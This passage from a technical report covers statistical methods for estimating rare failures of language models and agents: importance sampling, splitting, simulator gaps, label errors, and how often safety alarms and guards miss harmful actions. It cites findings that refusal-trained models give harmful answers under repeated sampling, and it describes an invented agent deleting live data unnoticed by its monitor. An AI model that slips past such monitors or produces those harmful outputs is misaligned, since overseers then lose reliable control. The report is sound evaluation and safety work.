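The more general remedy is the defensive mixture from the section on importance sampling, which draws a fixed share of scenarios from the base distribution. In the two-sided example, if half of the 10,000 draws come from the base distribution, about seven of those should fall below −3, each with a weight of just under 2 instead of 485 million. The estimate is roughly right, with a relative error of about 38%, and the standard error the tester calculates is usually about that large. If only a tenth of the draws come from the base distribution, the expected number below −3 is 1.35, and a quarter of tests find none.

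The random draws can reveal only failures common enough for plain Monte Carlo to find. If 5,000 draws produce no failure of an overlooked kind, the 95% upper confidence bound on that kind's probability is about 0.0006, four times the database agent's total missed-harm frequency. Uesato and colleagues' fallback of running plain Monte Carlo alongside the weighted method has the same limit.

Choosing the random share is a compromise, since every random draw means one fewer aimed at known failures. Hera He and Art Owen (2014), in *Optimal mixture weights in multiple importance sampling*, show that the variance is a convex function of the shares. Any local minimum is therefore also the global minimum, and a tester can estimate the best shares from the data as they arrive. But those data contain no information about kinds of failure that have not yet appeared, so a tester should set a minimum random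 share in advance.

### Limiting the largest weights

Clipping replaces any weight above a chosen cap with the cap. It makes estimates steadier but introduces a bias, and for a probability the bias is always downwards. If the tester of the database agent caps all weights at 0.3, a routine miss counts for a tenth of what it should. The typical error of the estimated missed-harm frequency falls by a factor of about 3.5, a big improvement by the usual standard of mean squared error, but the estimate now averages 0.000068, half the true value. This is a problem for someone deciding whether an agent is safe to use, because an estimate that was already usually too low is now too low on average as well.

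A common rule, which Ionides proposed in 2008, sets the cap at the average weight times √n. The cap rises as the sample grows, so the bias eventually disappears. With 3,000 tests of the database agent, the cap would be about 55, well above the largest weight, so the rule would change nothing. Vehtari and colleagues found that in other problems the rule often clips too severely. Their method, Pareto smoothing, replaces the largest weights with evenly spaced values from the fitted tail, which usually gives a smaller error. But when k is above 0.7, bias becomes the main part of the error, and the estimated standard error does not include it.

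*A weight-bounded importance sampling method for variance reduction* (2018) goes further and leaves out every scenario whose weight exceeds a threshold. It reports better results than defensive mixtures in its numerical examples, but the method assumes that the omitted scenarios contribute little to the total. For the database agent, a threshold of 1 would omit all routine actions, which account for 57% of the missed-harm frequency.

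### A fresh sample for the final estimate

Many proposals come from an adaptive search, which adjusts to the failures it finds. Reusing the search runs in the final estimate can bias it, because their results influenced which proposal and which runs the tester kept. Suppose the tester of the database agent runs the 3,000-action test three times and keeps the estimate of the missed-harm frequency with the smallest standard error. Tests without a routine miss have by far the smallest standard errors, so the tester would report too low a value more than 99.9% of the time. The average of all three estimates would be unbiased.

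The safe procedure is to finish the search, fix the proposal and the number of tests, and then draw new scenarios for the estimate. In the two-variable test, Arief and colleagues used 10,000 samples for the search and 20,000 new ones for the estimate. Aeckerle-Willems, Klebanov and Weissmann (2026), in *Error Bounds for Importance Sampling with Estimated Proposal Distributions*, analyse this two-stage design for proposals fitted to an earlier sample. One part of their error bounds shrinks as 1/√n, where n is the number of new draws, and another depends on how well the first sample captured its target distribution. They also study a defensive version that mixes in a fixed distribution with heavier tails, which keeps the weights stable where the fitted proposal is least accurate. The larger the fixed distribution's share, the less the final estimate benefits from the first stage.

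Fresh draws remove the bias from reuse but do not fix under-coverage. If the search never found the failures below −3, new draws from the same proposal will not include them either.

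## Rare failures of language models and agents

A language model can fail rarely for two reasons. The input may be unusual, such as a request with a combination of figures that the model nearly always gets wrong. Or the input may be ordinary, but the model picks its words partly at random and occasionally produces a bad answer. Let x be the input and f(x) the probability that the model fails on it. The overall failure probability is then

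P(F) = Σ p(x) · f(x)

This sum can be small because only a few inputs have a high f(x) or because f(x) is low for every input. The database agent's missed-harm frequency of 0.000139 could mean that 139 requests in a million always end in a miss, or that every request does so about once in 7,200 attempts. Developers could block the bad requests in the first case, but in the second they would have to block every request.

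Tests that run each input once can miss harmful answers that a model gives only rarely. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models on 313 harmful requests that the models had been trained to refuse. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely next word, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When it answered each request 10,000 times with random sampling, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

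### Unusual inputs

In an early study, *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) had small models always choose the most likely next token, so only the inputs were random. They drew these inputs from eight simple distributions, such as strings of hexadecimal characters, and tested methods for estimating how often a model would choose a particular token. Each method could run the model only 65,536 times. To find the true probabilities, which were between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs per distribution.

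One of their importance samplers chose input tokens more often if they tended to raise the target token's score. It sampled each token independently, so it could miss effects that depend on a combination of tokens, such as the last two being the same. Another sampler used Markov chain Monte Carlo to change one token at a time while taking the whole input into account. The study also estimated probabilities without sampling rare inputs, by fitting a distribution to the model's activations and extrapolating into its tail. One of these extrapolation methods, QLD, was later tested against splitting by Parulekar and Liu.

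Importance sampling was generally more accurate than extrapolation, but it has to find inputs that trigger the rare token. Parulekar and Liu point out that it also requires the exact probability of every input, which is easy to calculate for random hexadecimal characters but impossible for a customer's email.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, avoid this calculation by drawing test queries from the same source as the queries the model will receive in use. For each query, they measure the probability that the model's answer shows a given behaviour, which is f(x) for that behaviour. They then forecast how high this probability will be for the worst query in a much larger set. Let Q(n) be the value that only one query in n exceeds. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that for large n

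−log Q(n) = C · n^(−k)

where C and k are constants that they fit to the ten highest probabilities in the test. Suppose one query in 100 exceeds 0.001 and one in 1,000 exceeds 0.01. Then −log₁₀ Q falls from 3 to 2, so each tenfold increase in n multiplies it by two thirds. The forecast is 0.046 for the worst query in 10,000 and 0.13 for the worst in 100,000.

In tests with queries about making dangerous substances, 86% of the forecasts extrapolating from 900 queries to 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all test sizes, the forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the transformed probabilities. Most of the tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little computation, and did not count other ways of giving the same information. The method also assumes that queries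 in real use resemble the test queries.

An error of up to a factor of ten may be acceptable for a missed-harm frequency, but it is far too large for a miss rate. If a tester extrapolated P(M) and P(H) separately and each was wrong by a factor of ten in opposite directions, a true miss rate of 35% could be estimated as 0.35%.

When the tester writes the inputs, their probabilities are known and the cross-entropy method can learn which ones to favour. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) turned school mathematics problems into templates with blanks for names and numbers. This gave about 100,000 versions of each problem, all equally likely under the base distribution. The proposal chose the value for each blank independently, and each round raised the probability of values that had led to wrong answers. The researchers also used a defensive mixture.

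Importance sampling works when a few values cause most of the errors. In one template, 82% of the errors by gpt-oss-20b, an open model, came from problems in which two sevenths of the balls were blue. In another, 81% of the errors by Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite involved an area of 35, because the model got 35 × 43 wrong. Importance sampling reduced the number of tests needed for Gemini on that template by a factor of 156, the largest reduction in the study. Many of the other reductions were less than fivefold.

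The 156-fold saving on this template also depended on a majority vote. Kim and colleagues counted a failure only when the most common of several answers was wrong, which removes most of the randomness in the outcome. That saving was with 16 answers per vote, and with four it was only 6%. Their method uses a proposal designed to be proportional to p(x) · f(x), although p(x) · √f(x) is best when outcomes are random. An agent usually acts on its first answer, so concentrating samples on its failures is likely to be harder.

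The savings are also a best case. Kim and colleagues knew the true error rates, so they could report the most efficient settings among those whose confidence intervals had proved reliable. An ordinary tester could not make that choice. "Five nines" means 99.999% reliability, or an error rate of 0.001%, but most of the measured error rates were 0.01% or higher. The method still separated models that a benchmark would score as equally good. On one template, Qwen2.5-Math-7B was wrong 0.061% of the time and gpt-oss-20b 0.025%.

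Providers of commercial models often don't expose the models' internal numbers, so testers can see only prompts and responses. Eshra and colleagues designed their splitting method, which produced the earlier estimate for Claude Sonnet 4.6, for such models. It starts with a list of random numbers and uses the vocabulary of a small separate model to convert them into a 40-token prompt. Small changes to the numbers produce related prompts, which allows copies to diverge. Using 1,900 prompts, the method estimated that GPT-5.4 produces at least 20,000 tokens in response to 1.3% of such prompts. In nearly all of these cases, hidden reasoning used up the whole token allowance and the model returned no visible text.

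These probabilities depend heavily on the artificial prompts. When Eshra and colleagues changed the small model that supplies the vocabulary, the estimate for Nemotron-Nano-9B fell from 55% to 0.9%. They describe the results as reference measures for comparing models, not as rates in real use. To estimate how often uncertainty signals miss harmful errors, a tester would need a generator that turns random numbers into realistic requests in realistic proportions. The earlier stress tests of language-model planners for driving also varied the input but assigned no probabilities to the changes.

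### Unusual outputs from ordinary inputs

For a fixed input, the tester can usually calculate the weight, because a language model assigns a probability to every token it might write. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities. Angell and colleagues draw answers from a variant of the model that they altered to fail more often. The weight of each answer is its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the variant. To keep the weights from varying too much, they can blend the variant's token probabilities with the original's, or let the original model finish an answer that the variant started. They use the cross-entropy method to choose the strength of the alteration and the amount of blending.

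Angell and colleagues' estimates matched those from 10,000 random answers while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. For example, 500 samples were enough to estimate a probability of about 1 in 10,000. The comparison is little help in judging estimates for much rarer answers, because 10,000 random answers will usually contain none. Angell and colleagues excluded requests that produced no harmful random answers. Some of their other estimates are as low as 5 in a trillion, far below anything they could check.

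They also had a language model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make harmful answers more likely. The probability of a harmful answer often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request to the model Phi-4, the estimate was about 1 in a million for the original wording and 19% for the worst rewording. If users chose the 25 rewordings equally often, the worst one alone would make the average probability at least 0.76%, about 8,000 times the estimate for the original. A precise estimate for one wording can therefore be very far from the rate in real use, which also depends on how people phrase their requests.

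A failure-prone variant of a model can still miss some kinds of failure. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) studied models fine-tuned to write secure code. In one test, the model has to compare two secret codes without the comparison time revealing anything about them, and it fails if it uses an ordinary equality check. Reweighting worked well for such one-line answers, where the failure has a single form. For longer functions it was sometimes far off because of under-coverage: the insecure code took several forms, and the variant did not reproduce all of them.

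Their alternative is to extrapolate. They define a family of models with one adjustable setting, α, which makes the failure steadily more common. They measure the failure rate P(α) at a setting where failures are frequent, and assume that log P(α) is a straight line from there back to the model under test. The slope comes from the same batch of answers, because

slope of log P(α) = average of [ slope of log p(y) ] over the failures

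where p(y) is the probability of answer y at setting α. The failure rate is the sum of the probabilities of all failing answers, so its relative rate of change is the average of theirs, each in proportion to its probability. With up to about 1,000 labelled answers, 37 of 41 estimates were within a factor of three of the reference value, for probabilities down to about 1 in 100,000. But nothing guarantees that the line is straight, and the method requires token probabilities from two versions of the model.

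Yang and colleagues estimated the probabilities of rarer events by training a copy of the model to serve as the proposal. They train it with a smooth score that rises as the event becomes more likely, whereas the method of Angell and colleagues needs examples of the failure to build and tune its variant, and those may be hard to obtain. Yang and colleagues tested more than 300 events with known probabilities, some as low as 1 in a billion, on GPT-2 and a 2.6-billion-parameter model. For events rarer than 1 in 10 million that depended on particular tokens appearing, the method was on average over 800 times more efficient than plain Monte Carlo, including training. With 128 samples on GPT-2, an estimate could still normally be off by a factor of 16. Agents motivated this work, but all the tests were on ordinary text.

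Statistical physicists have long used another approach to study rare changes in molecules. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, applied it to a small model that writes children's stories, to find how often its text would be very hard to read. They sample from tilted distributions, in which an answer's probability is proportional to

p(y) · exp(λ · s(y))

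where s(y) is a readability score and λ controls the strength of the tilt. To do this, they cut the current story at a random point, have the original model write a new ending, and accept or reject the result according to its score. They then combine runs with different values of λ. The factor p(y) appears in both the top and the bottom of each weight and cancels, so the tester needs only the text and its scores.

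Using about as many tokens as 4.2 million ordinary stories, the method estimated probabilities orders of magnitude lower than direct sampling could. Doubling the number of steps changed some estimates of the lowest probabilities by nearly their own size, so Dorman and colleagues trust only the order of magnitude. Many of the hardest texts were nonsense, including one about a rhinoceros whose name repeats one syllable dozens of times. The method also needs a score that changes gradually. When Yang and colleagues tried it on their events, it found none of the events rarer than about 1 in 100,000. Liu and colleagues split unfinished answers, which also avoids token ratios.

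### Which parts of an agent's weight cancel

An agent's run alternates between the agent's own output and whatever comes back from tools, websites and people. The tester can calculate the probability of the agent's tokens if the model reveals them, but usually has no idea how likely a particular web page or customer reply was. Let x be the starting conditions, aₜ the agent's output at step t, and oₜ the result that comes back. The probability of the whole run is

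p(run) = p(x) · Π p(aₜ | history) · e(oₜ | history, aₜ)

where e is the probability that the surroundings return that result. The importance weight divides this by the same expression for the proposal, and every factor that the tester left alone cancels.

| What the tester skews | Weight | What the tester has to know |
|---|---|---|
| Starting conditions | p(x) / q(x) | How common each starting condition is in real use |
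| The agent's own tokens | Π p(aₜ) / q(aₜ) | Token probabilities under the original and the variant |
| Tool results | Π e(oₜ) / e′(oₜ) | How often the tool gives each result in real use |

Kim and colleagues use the weight in the top row, which does not include the randomness of the model's answers. It is the only one of the three weights that works when the tester can neither see a commercial model's token probabilities nor model the tools. Angell and colleagues derive the weight in the middle row for conversations with a simulated user, but leave testing it to future work.

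Suppose a customer asks the database agent to update some prices. The original agent has a 0.02 probability of skipping a check on which records the update will change, and the variant has a 0.2 probability. After skipping it, the original has a 0.05 probability of writing a command that also changes archived orders, and the variant has a 0.5 probability. If the two versions otherwise behave alike, a run with both errors has a weight of 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.01. The tester doesn't need to know how often customers make this request or how often the database contains archived orders.

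The environment's factors cancel only if it responds to both versions in the same way. If the variant runs more slowly and triggers more time-outs, for example, the factors for the time-outs don't cancel. The agent's tokens must also include any hidden reasoning, because it affects what the variant does next.

A factor that cancels also receives no help from the proposal. If a deletion does harm only when the connection fails halfway through, a more failure-prone agent will not make the connection fail more often. The tester can intercept tool calls and return an error with probability δ, and otherwise pass on the real result. Every ordinary result then has a weight of 1/(1 − δ), whatever its probability, and an error has a weight of

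e / (δ + (1 − δ) · e)

where e is now the tool's natural error rate at that step. With δ at 0.2 and a natural error rate of 1%, the weights are 1.25 and 0.048. The tester therefore needs only the error rate, which the agent's logs may supply, provided that the artificial errors look like real ones.

Importance sampling is less efficient on long runs, because a variant usually differs slightly from the original even on tokens unrelated to the failure. A Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.01 per token adds up to 20 over 2,000 such tokens, which multiplies the required number of runs by roughly e²⁰, or 485 million. One remedy, as in Feng and colleagues' traffic tests, is to use the variant only at critical steps, such as just before the agent changes data.

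### Fresh tasks for the final comparison

Agent runs are expensive, so testers often have only a few hundred and are tempted to use the same runs both to find a pattern and to confirm it. *Selection-Aware Stress Testing for Interactive Agents* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measured whether such patterns hold on new tasks. It used 80 tasks from τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents use tools to help simulated customers. Each model ran each task twice with each of three workflows, for a total of 480 runs per model. The workflows were a basic one, one with planning and verification steps, and one that asks for approval before irreversible actions.

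Half of the tasks were used for discovery and the other half for confirmation. With Qwen3-8B, the planning workflow succeeded 3.75 percentage points more often than the basic one on the discovery tasks, but the two succeeded equally often on the confirmation tasks. With Qwen2.5-7B, the approval workflow led on the discovery tasks instead, and its 2.5-point lead on the confirmation tasks was too uncertain to count as confirmed.

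Xu and colleagues also looked for mixtures of tasks in which a workflow's advantage shrinks. They weighted tasks using only what is known before a run, such as the length of the goal or the tools it requires, and fixed each weighting rule before looking at the confirmation results. Small changes to the discovery tasks led to very different rules, so none was stable enough to reuse. These weights shift the tests towards difficult mixtures rather than correcting them to match real use, but the danger is the same as when search runs are reused for a final estimate.

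The study was too small to show that the workflows are equally good. Repeated runs of one task are not independent, so the sample size for the confirmation was 40 tasks, not 240 runs, and reweighting cut the effective sample size to about 20. Even 480 independent runs without a failure would only show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 0.6%, which is 45 times the database agent's missed-harm frequency.

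### Adding the uncertainty signal

No published study appears to have estimated an agent's miss rate by reweighting runs from a skewed proposal distribution. The studies above count failures without considering whether any signal gave a warning. Adding a signal takes little extra computation, but the tester has to record it correctly.

The proposal distribution has to make both harmful actions and wrong predictions more common. If a variant of the agent correctly predicts that it will delete the live database and then does so, it has not produced a harmful misprediction. The tester can avoid miscounting such cases by treating the prediction as part of the agent's output and including its tokens in the importance weight.

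The uncertainty signal has to come from the original model. A variant trained to fail may give its bad answers with high confidence, and its signal then doesn't measure the uncertainty of the model that people will use. If the signal is based on token probabilities, the tester feeds the recorded run through the original model, which is already necessary to calculate the weight. If it is based on disagreement among several answers, the tester samples those answers from the original model at each point in the run. These extra samples have the same distribution under p and q, so their probabilities cancel in the weight.

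In real use, an alarm might stop the agent before it acts. During the test, the run should continue after an alarm in an isolated copy of the system, because P(H) includes harmful mispredictions that raised an alarm. The miss rate is then the ratio of weighted sums given earlier, where each run has the same weight in both sums.

In this invented example, a variant of the database agent has produced 200 harmful mispredictions.

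| Kind of failure | Number found | Weight of each | Missed by the original's signal | Missed by the variant's signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price update that alters archived orders | 40 | 0.01 | 32 | 38 |
| Bulk deletion on the live system | 160 | 0.001 | 16 | 120 |
| Miss rate without weights | – | – | 24% | 79% |
| Miss rate with weights | – | – | 60% | 89% |

The correct estimate is 60%. Without the weights, the many bulk deletions obscure the signal's weakness on price updates. Using the variant's signal makes the alarm look much worse than it is. Weighting only the misses would be worse still, because dividing their weighted total of 0.336 by 200 gives a miss rate of 0.17%.

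Recording the signal is simpler when the alarm is a separate program. *DreamGuard* (2026) uses a world model to predict the result of an agent's next action, then gives one score for immediate danger and another for risk that builds up over the run. The guard in *JANUS* (Xiong, Hao and colleagues, 2026) forecasts where a run is heading before judging whether it is safe. On four benchmarks, it improved protection by an average of 15.9 percentage points over other guards, while agents completed 5.1 percentage points more of the harmless tasks. The mix of tasks in a benchmark may differ from the mix in real use, so these averages do not give the miss rate in real use.

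Both guards measure risk rather than uncertainty, but a tester would count their misses the same way. Their scores depend on what happened in the run, not on which version of the agent produced it. A tester could therefore replay one set of weighted runs through both guards, with blocking turned off, and compare their miss rates on the same harmful mispredictions. DreamGuard averages its build-up score over recent steps, so the tester would have to replay each run from the beginning.

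## What the estimate inherits from the simulator, the usage model and the labels

Importance weights correct only for the known difference between the proposal distribution q and the base distribution p. The proof that a weighted estimate is unbiased assumes that three inputs are exact: the tester's figures for p, the simulator's results, and the labels that record whether an action did harm. If any of them is wrong, the estimate converges to the correct value for the modelled world, which differs from the real one. The standard error still shrinks as the sample grows, so it doesn't reveal the mistake.

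### How often each scenario occurs

Testers estimate the base distribution from records of traffic or use. O'Kelly and colleagues, who trained their traffic model on motorway recordings, point out that a failure probability is meaningful only to the extent that the base distribution can be estimated.

Estimated frequencies are least certain for rare scenarios. If a class of action appears c times in a log, its estimated frequency has a relative error of roughly 1/√c. A log of 10,000 actions by the database agent should contain about ten hazardous ones, so their frequency is uncertain by about 32%, while the frequency of routine actions is uncertain by 0.1%. For a class that never appears, the log gives only an upper limit on its frequency, about 3 in 10,000.

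Fitting a smooth curve to the log can hide this uncertainty. In the earlier cut-in example, sharpness followed an exponential distribution with mean 1, and the car crashed at 14 or more. Suppose one driver in 100 cuts in twice as sharply on average. The overall mean rises by only 1%, too little to detect in a log of 1,000 cut-ins, but crashes become 12 times as common. Importance sampling would still estimate the fitted curve's crash rate to within 10% after about 1,900 tests, but that rate would be a twelfth of the true one.

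An error in the frequency of one class affects the miss rate in a predictable way. Suppose the tester's figure for the class is k times the true one, so that every test from the class has k times the correct weight. Let s be the class's true share of all harmful mispredictions, and r the miss rate within the class. The estimated miss rate is then approximately

R + (r − R) · (k − 1)s / (1 + (k − 1)s)

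Overestimating a class's frequency moves the estimated miss rate towards that class's own miss rate, and underestimating it moves the estimate away. The table shows the effect of tenfold errors in frequency for the database agent, whose true miss rate is 35% and whose true missed-harm frequency is 0.000139. The last row assumes, as before, that all harm from routine actions comes from the 1% of them that are price updates touching archived orders.

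| Class with the wrong frequency | Miss rate, frequency ten times too low | Miss rate, ten times too high | Missed-harm frequency, ten times too low | Missed-harm frequency, ten times too high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous actions | 55% | 14% | 0.000121 | 0.000318 |
| Unusual actions | 34% | 38% | 0.000104 | 0.000492 |
| Price updates touching archived orders | 22% | 66% | 0.000068 | 0.000851 |

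Misjudging the frequency of unusual actions hardly changes the estimated miss rate, because their own miss rate of 40% is close to the overall one. Overestimating the frequency of hazardous actions makes the alarm look better but the agent look more dangerous. The effective sample size and the other diagnostics can't reveal any of these errors, because they use the same figures for p. Without running new tests, a tester can recalculate the weights under several plausible sets of frequencies and report the range of estimates.

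The base distribution also drifts after deployment. A scenario includes the action the agent proposes, so an updated model can change the distribution even if customers keep making the same requests. Suppose the company starts using the database agent for bulk clean-ups, and hazardous actions rise from 0.1% to 1% of use. The true miss rate falls to 14%, but the number of misses per million actions rises from 139 to 318. The tester can reuse the old results with new weights if only the mix of scenarios has changed, but has to run the scenarios again if the model, its tools or the uncertainty signal has changed, because the old results may no longer hold.

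### Harm that the simulator cannot show

Suppose price updates alter archived orders because of a trigger, a rule that the database runs automatically. The agent has no information about the trigger and predicts that the archived orders will stay the same. They do stay the same in the test copy of the database, which has no triggers, so the tester records a correct prediction. All the routine harm disappears from both sums in the miss-rate estimate, which comes out at 20% instead of 35%. A small sample could also produce 20% by chance, as the previous sections showed, but here the estimate stays at 20% however many tests the tester runs.

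If the agent and the simulator share a mistake, the uncertainty signal will probably look better than it is, because the simulation leaves out the harm that the mistake would cause. The signal tends to stay low when the agent is confident, so the omitted harms are likely to be ones it would miss. The risk is greatest when a language model simulates the environment and resembles the model that makes the agent's predictions.

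Driving experiments show how far simulated and real failures can differ. In *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025) ran a model car around indoor tracks with obstacles and repeated the runs in a simulator. One driving system located obstacles with a depth sensor and planned a path around them. The other was a neural network that steered directly from camera images. The researchers also tested two hybrid setups, in which the real car drove on simulated sensor data or on real sensor data with virtual objects added. The table gives the number of runs that ended in a collision or off the track.

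| System and track | Real | Fully simulated | Real car, simulated sensors | Real car and sensors, virtual objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth sensor and planner, difficult layout | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Camera network, difficult layout | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Camera network, unfamiliar room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | – | 3 of 3 |

The numbers are small, but the researchers could trace the cause of the real failures in the first row. When they gave the planner the true positions of the obstacles, the real car completed all eight runs. The failures therefore came from perception errors, which the simulator's idealised sensor didn't reproduce. In the second row, by contrast, the simulator produced failures that didn't happen on the real track.

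The hybrid with real sensors matched the real number of failures in all three rows. For a database agent, the nearest equivalent would be to run the real software on a recent snapshot of the live data, including its triggers, and simulate only actions that are unsafe to repeat, such as outgoing payments.

Evidence of this kind is scarce even for cars. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviews 235 studies that measured or tried to reduce the gap between simulation and reality. Of these, 107 compared sensor data or perception, but only 34 reported safety outcomes such as crashes. A more realistic image does not necessarily change how the car drives, while a small timing error can turn a pass into a failure if the car is close to its braking limit. The review recommends running the same scenarios in simulation and in reality and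 publishing all four combinations of pass and fail. Scenarios that pass in simulation but fail in reality matter most for a missed-harm frequency.

### Putting measured errors into the simulator

A simulator can include realistic perception errors without producing realistic images. In *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling of Perception Error Models*, Innes and Ramamoorthy (2022) took a detector trained on photographs of real traffic and recorded which of 37,498 labelled obstacles it detected. They then trained a small network, called a perception error model, to predict the chance of detection from 14 numbers describing an obstacle's type, position and rotation, and how much of it was hidden. In the simulator, this network replaced both the camera and the detector.

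In the simulation, one car follows another at 70 kilometres an hour, and the car in front brakes sharply. The rear car brakes if it detects an obstacle within 10 metres, so it crashes only if the detector fails many times in a row. Plain Monte Carlo produced no crashes in 10,000 runs. Innes and Ramamoorthy used the cross-entropy method to learn a proposal that lowers the chance of detection as the cars get closer. After ten rounds of 100 runs, 52 of the final 100 runs crashed, and the estimated crash probability was 5 × 10⁻¹⁵, with a standard error of 4 × 10⁻¹⁵. A cruder proposal, which gave the detector a 50% chance of detecting the car in front at every step, produced more crashes, but its estimate was 33 orders of magnitude lower because those crashes were so improbable.

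The figure of 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ applies only to the modelled detector. The model leaves out false detections, which could make a car brake for no reason. It also assumes that the 14 numbers explain all the variation in the detector's performance, which Innes and Ramamoorthy say is probably untrue, since weather, time of day and reflections matter too. Once those numbers are given, the model treats the error at each step as independent of the error at the step before. But glare that hides a car in one image will probably hide it in the next. If glare hid the car throughout one approach in a million, the crash probability would be at least 10⁻⁶, or 200 million times the estimate.

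A tester could build a similar model for an agent's tools by measuring how often the tools time out, return old data or report success when they have failed. The same caution applies, because a tool that returns old data once may keep doing so for the rest of the session.

### Combining cheap and detailed simulators

Detailed simulators are slow, so testers often want to run most scenarios in a faster one. In *SimFusion*, Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues (2026) train a classifier on scenarios already run in both simulators to predict whether the two will agree on a new scenario's outcome. If the predicted probability of agreement is high enough, the scenario runs only in the faster simulator; otherwise it runs in the detailed one. In tests of two driving systems, a search using this method found on average 2.1 times as many failures as one using only the detailed simulator, with 31% fewer detailed-simulator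 runs.

The simulators agreed on 62% to 79% of the scenarios, depending on the driving system. But most of these were scenarios the system passed in both simulators, and the less detailed simulator reproduced only 11% to 25% of the failures in the detailed one. Overall agreement therefore gives little idea of how many failures the less detailed simulator misses, just as an alarm's silence on harmless actions gives little idea of how many harmful ones it misses.

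Sorokin and colleagues also took a sample of scenarios that had passed in the simpler simulator and ran them in the detailed one for the first time. In the two cases they report, 20% and 16% of these scenarios failed. A search for failures can still be useful if it misses some, but an estimate of P(H) or P(M) that counted these scenarios as safe would be too low. A tester can correct the estimate by rerunning a random sample of the scenarios that passed in the simpler simulator and weighting each failure found by the inverse of its chance of selection. This removes the simpler simulator's bias relative to the detailed one, but not the detailed simulator's own errors.

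### Correcting a simulator with real trials

Real trials can correct a simulator in the same way that human labels correct an automatic judge. Testers run a small random sample of scenarios both in reality and in simulation, then add the average difference (real minus simulated) to the average of all the simulated results. *Sim2Val* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) shows that the gain in precision depends on the correlation between real and simulated results. Even with many extra simulations, a correlation of 0.5 reduces the variance by only a quarter.

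*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) tested the correction on a robot arm that picks up objects, using 60 paired trials and hundreds of extra simulations. The correction saved more than 25% of the real trials when the correlation was 0.72, more than 20% when it was 0.59, and none when it was about zero.

Both studies estimate average performance, and Luo and colleagues leave rare, extreme outcomes to other methods. A random sample of 60 real actions by the database agent would have about a 2% chance of containing a harmful misprediction. The paired runs would therefore nearly always show no harm in either setting, and the correction would be zero even if the simulator left out the trigger. The tester would have to choose riskier actions for the paired runs, with known probabilities, and weight the differences.

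### Wrong labels

When harm is rare, even a very accurate judge can make the estimated miss rate badly wrong. Suppose the database agent takes a million actions, and a language model judge labels each one as a harmful misprediction or not. The judge labels all 399 harmful mispredictions correctly, but it also mislabels one in every 1,000 of the other actions as harmful. For simplicity, assume those other actions are all harmless. The alarm goes off on 5% of harmless actions.

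| | Judge flags as harmful | Alarm went off | No alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real harmful mispredictions | 399 | 260 | 139 |
| Harmless actions wrongly flagged | 1,000 | 50 | 950 |
| Total | 1,399 | 310 | 1,089 |

The apparent miss rate is 1,089/1,399, or 78%, although the true rate is 35%. The apparent frequency of missed harm is nearly eight times the true frequency. Most of the false labels count as misses because the alarm is usually silent when nothing is wrong. An alarm with fewer false alarms would therefore have a slightly higher apparent miss rate.

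Subtracting the expected number of false labels would work only if the tester knew the judge's error rate very precisely. If the judge wrongly flagged 1 action per 1,000 but the tester assumed 0.9, about 95 false misses would remain after the subtraction, compared with 139 real ones.

A careful second check of the flagged cases is more dependable. People can review all 1,399 instead of the original million actions, and if they make no mistakes, they recover the true 35%. To save effort, they can check all 310 flagged actions that set off the alarm and a random 300 of the 1,089 that did not. About 38 of those 300 should be real errors, which scales up to 138 misses among all 1,089. The estimated miss rate is 138/398, or 35%, with a standard error of about 3 percentage points.

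In a skewed test, reviewers should begin with the flagged cases that have the largest weights. In the equal-numbers test, which has 10,000 actions of each class, the same judge would flag about 11 routine actions, ten of them wrongly. The weighted miss rate would again be 78%. Checking only those 11 would lower it to 36%, because the false labels in the other two classes have small weights.

A second check of flagged cases can't find harm that the judge overlooked. If the judge recognised 90% of the harmful cases that set off the alarm but only half of those that did not, a perfect review of its flags would give a miss rate of 23%. This resembles verification bias, and the remedy is again to label a random sample of unflagged actions. Some harm also takes time to appear. The agent that changed a computer's Python version might finish its task successfully, and someone might notice the broken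 services only a week later. Labels assigned at the end of the session would record no harm.

### Alarm thresholds in a new setting

A miss rate applies to one threshold, and a threshold that works as intended in one setting may not in another. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) tested alarms on simulated robot arms controlled by neural networks. One alarm used a small network that took the controlling network's internal activations as input. The researchers set its threshold to give false alarms on 5% of successful runs in the validation data. On new tasks, it gave false alarms on 26.5% of successful runs, averaged over three repetitions with three held-out tasks each. A simpler alarm, which counted the steps since the arm last made progress, had the same 5% target and gave false alarms on about 7%, but its test included familiar tasks.

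An alarm that goes off five times too often probably misses fewer failures than intended, but its operators are unlikely to leave it that way. In the study's cost model, where every alarm stops the robot and restarts the task, even an alarm that recognised every failure immediately would cost more than it saved if it also stopped more than about 2% to 3% of successful runs. If the operators raise the threshold to reduce false alarms, the miss rate measured at the old threshold no longer applies.

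The simulator's rules can also make an alarm look better than it is. All 262 failures in the study ended when the robot reached a limit of 220 steps, so a score that only counted steps separated failures from successes perfectly. When the researchers used only the early part of each run, the AUROC of the alarm based on lack of progress fell from 0.979 to 0.637.

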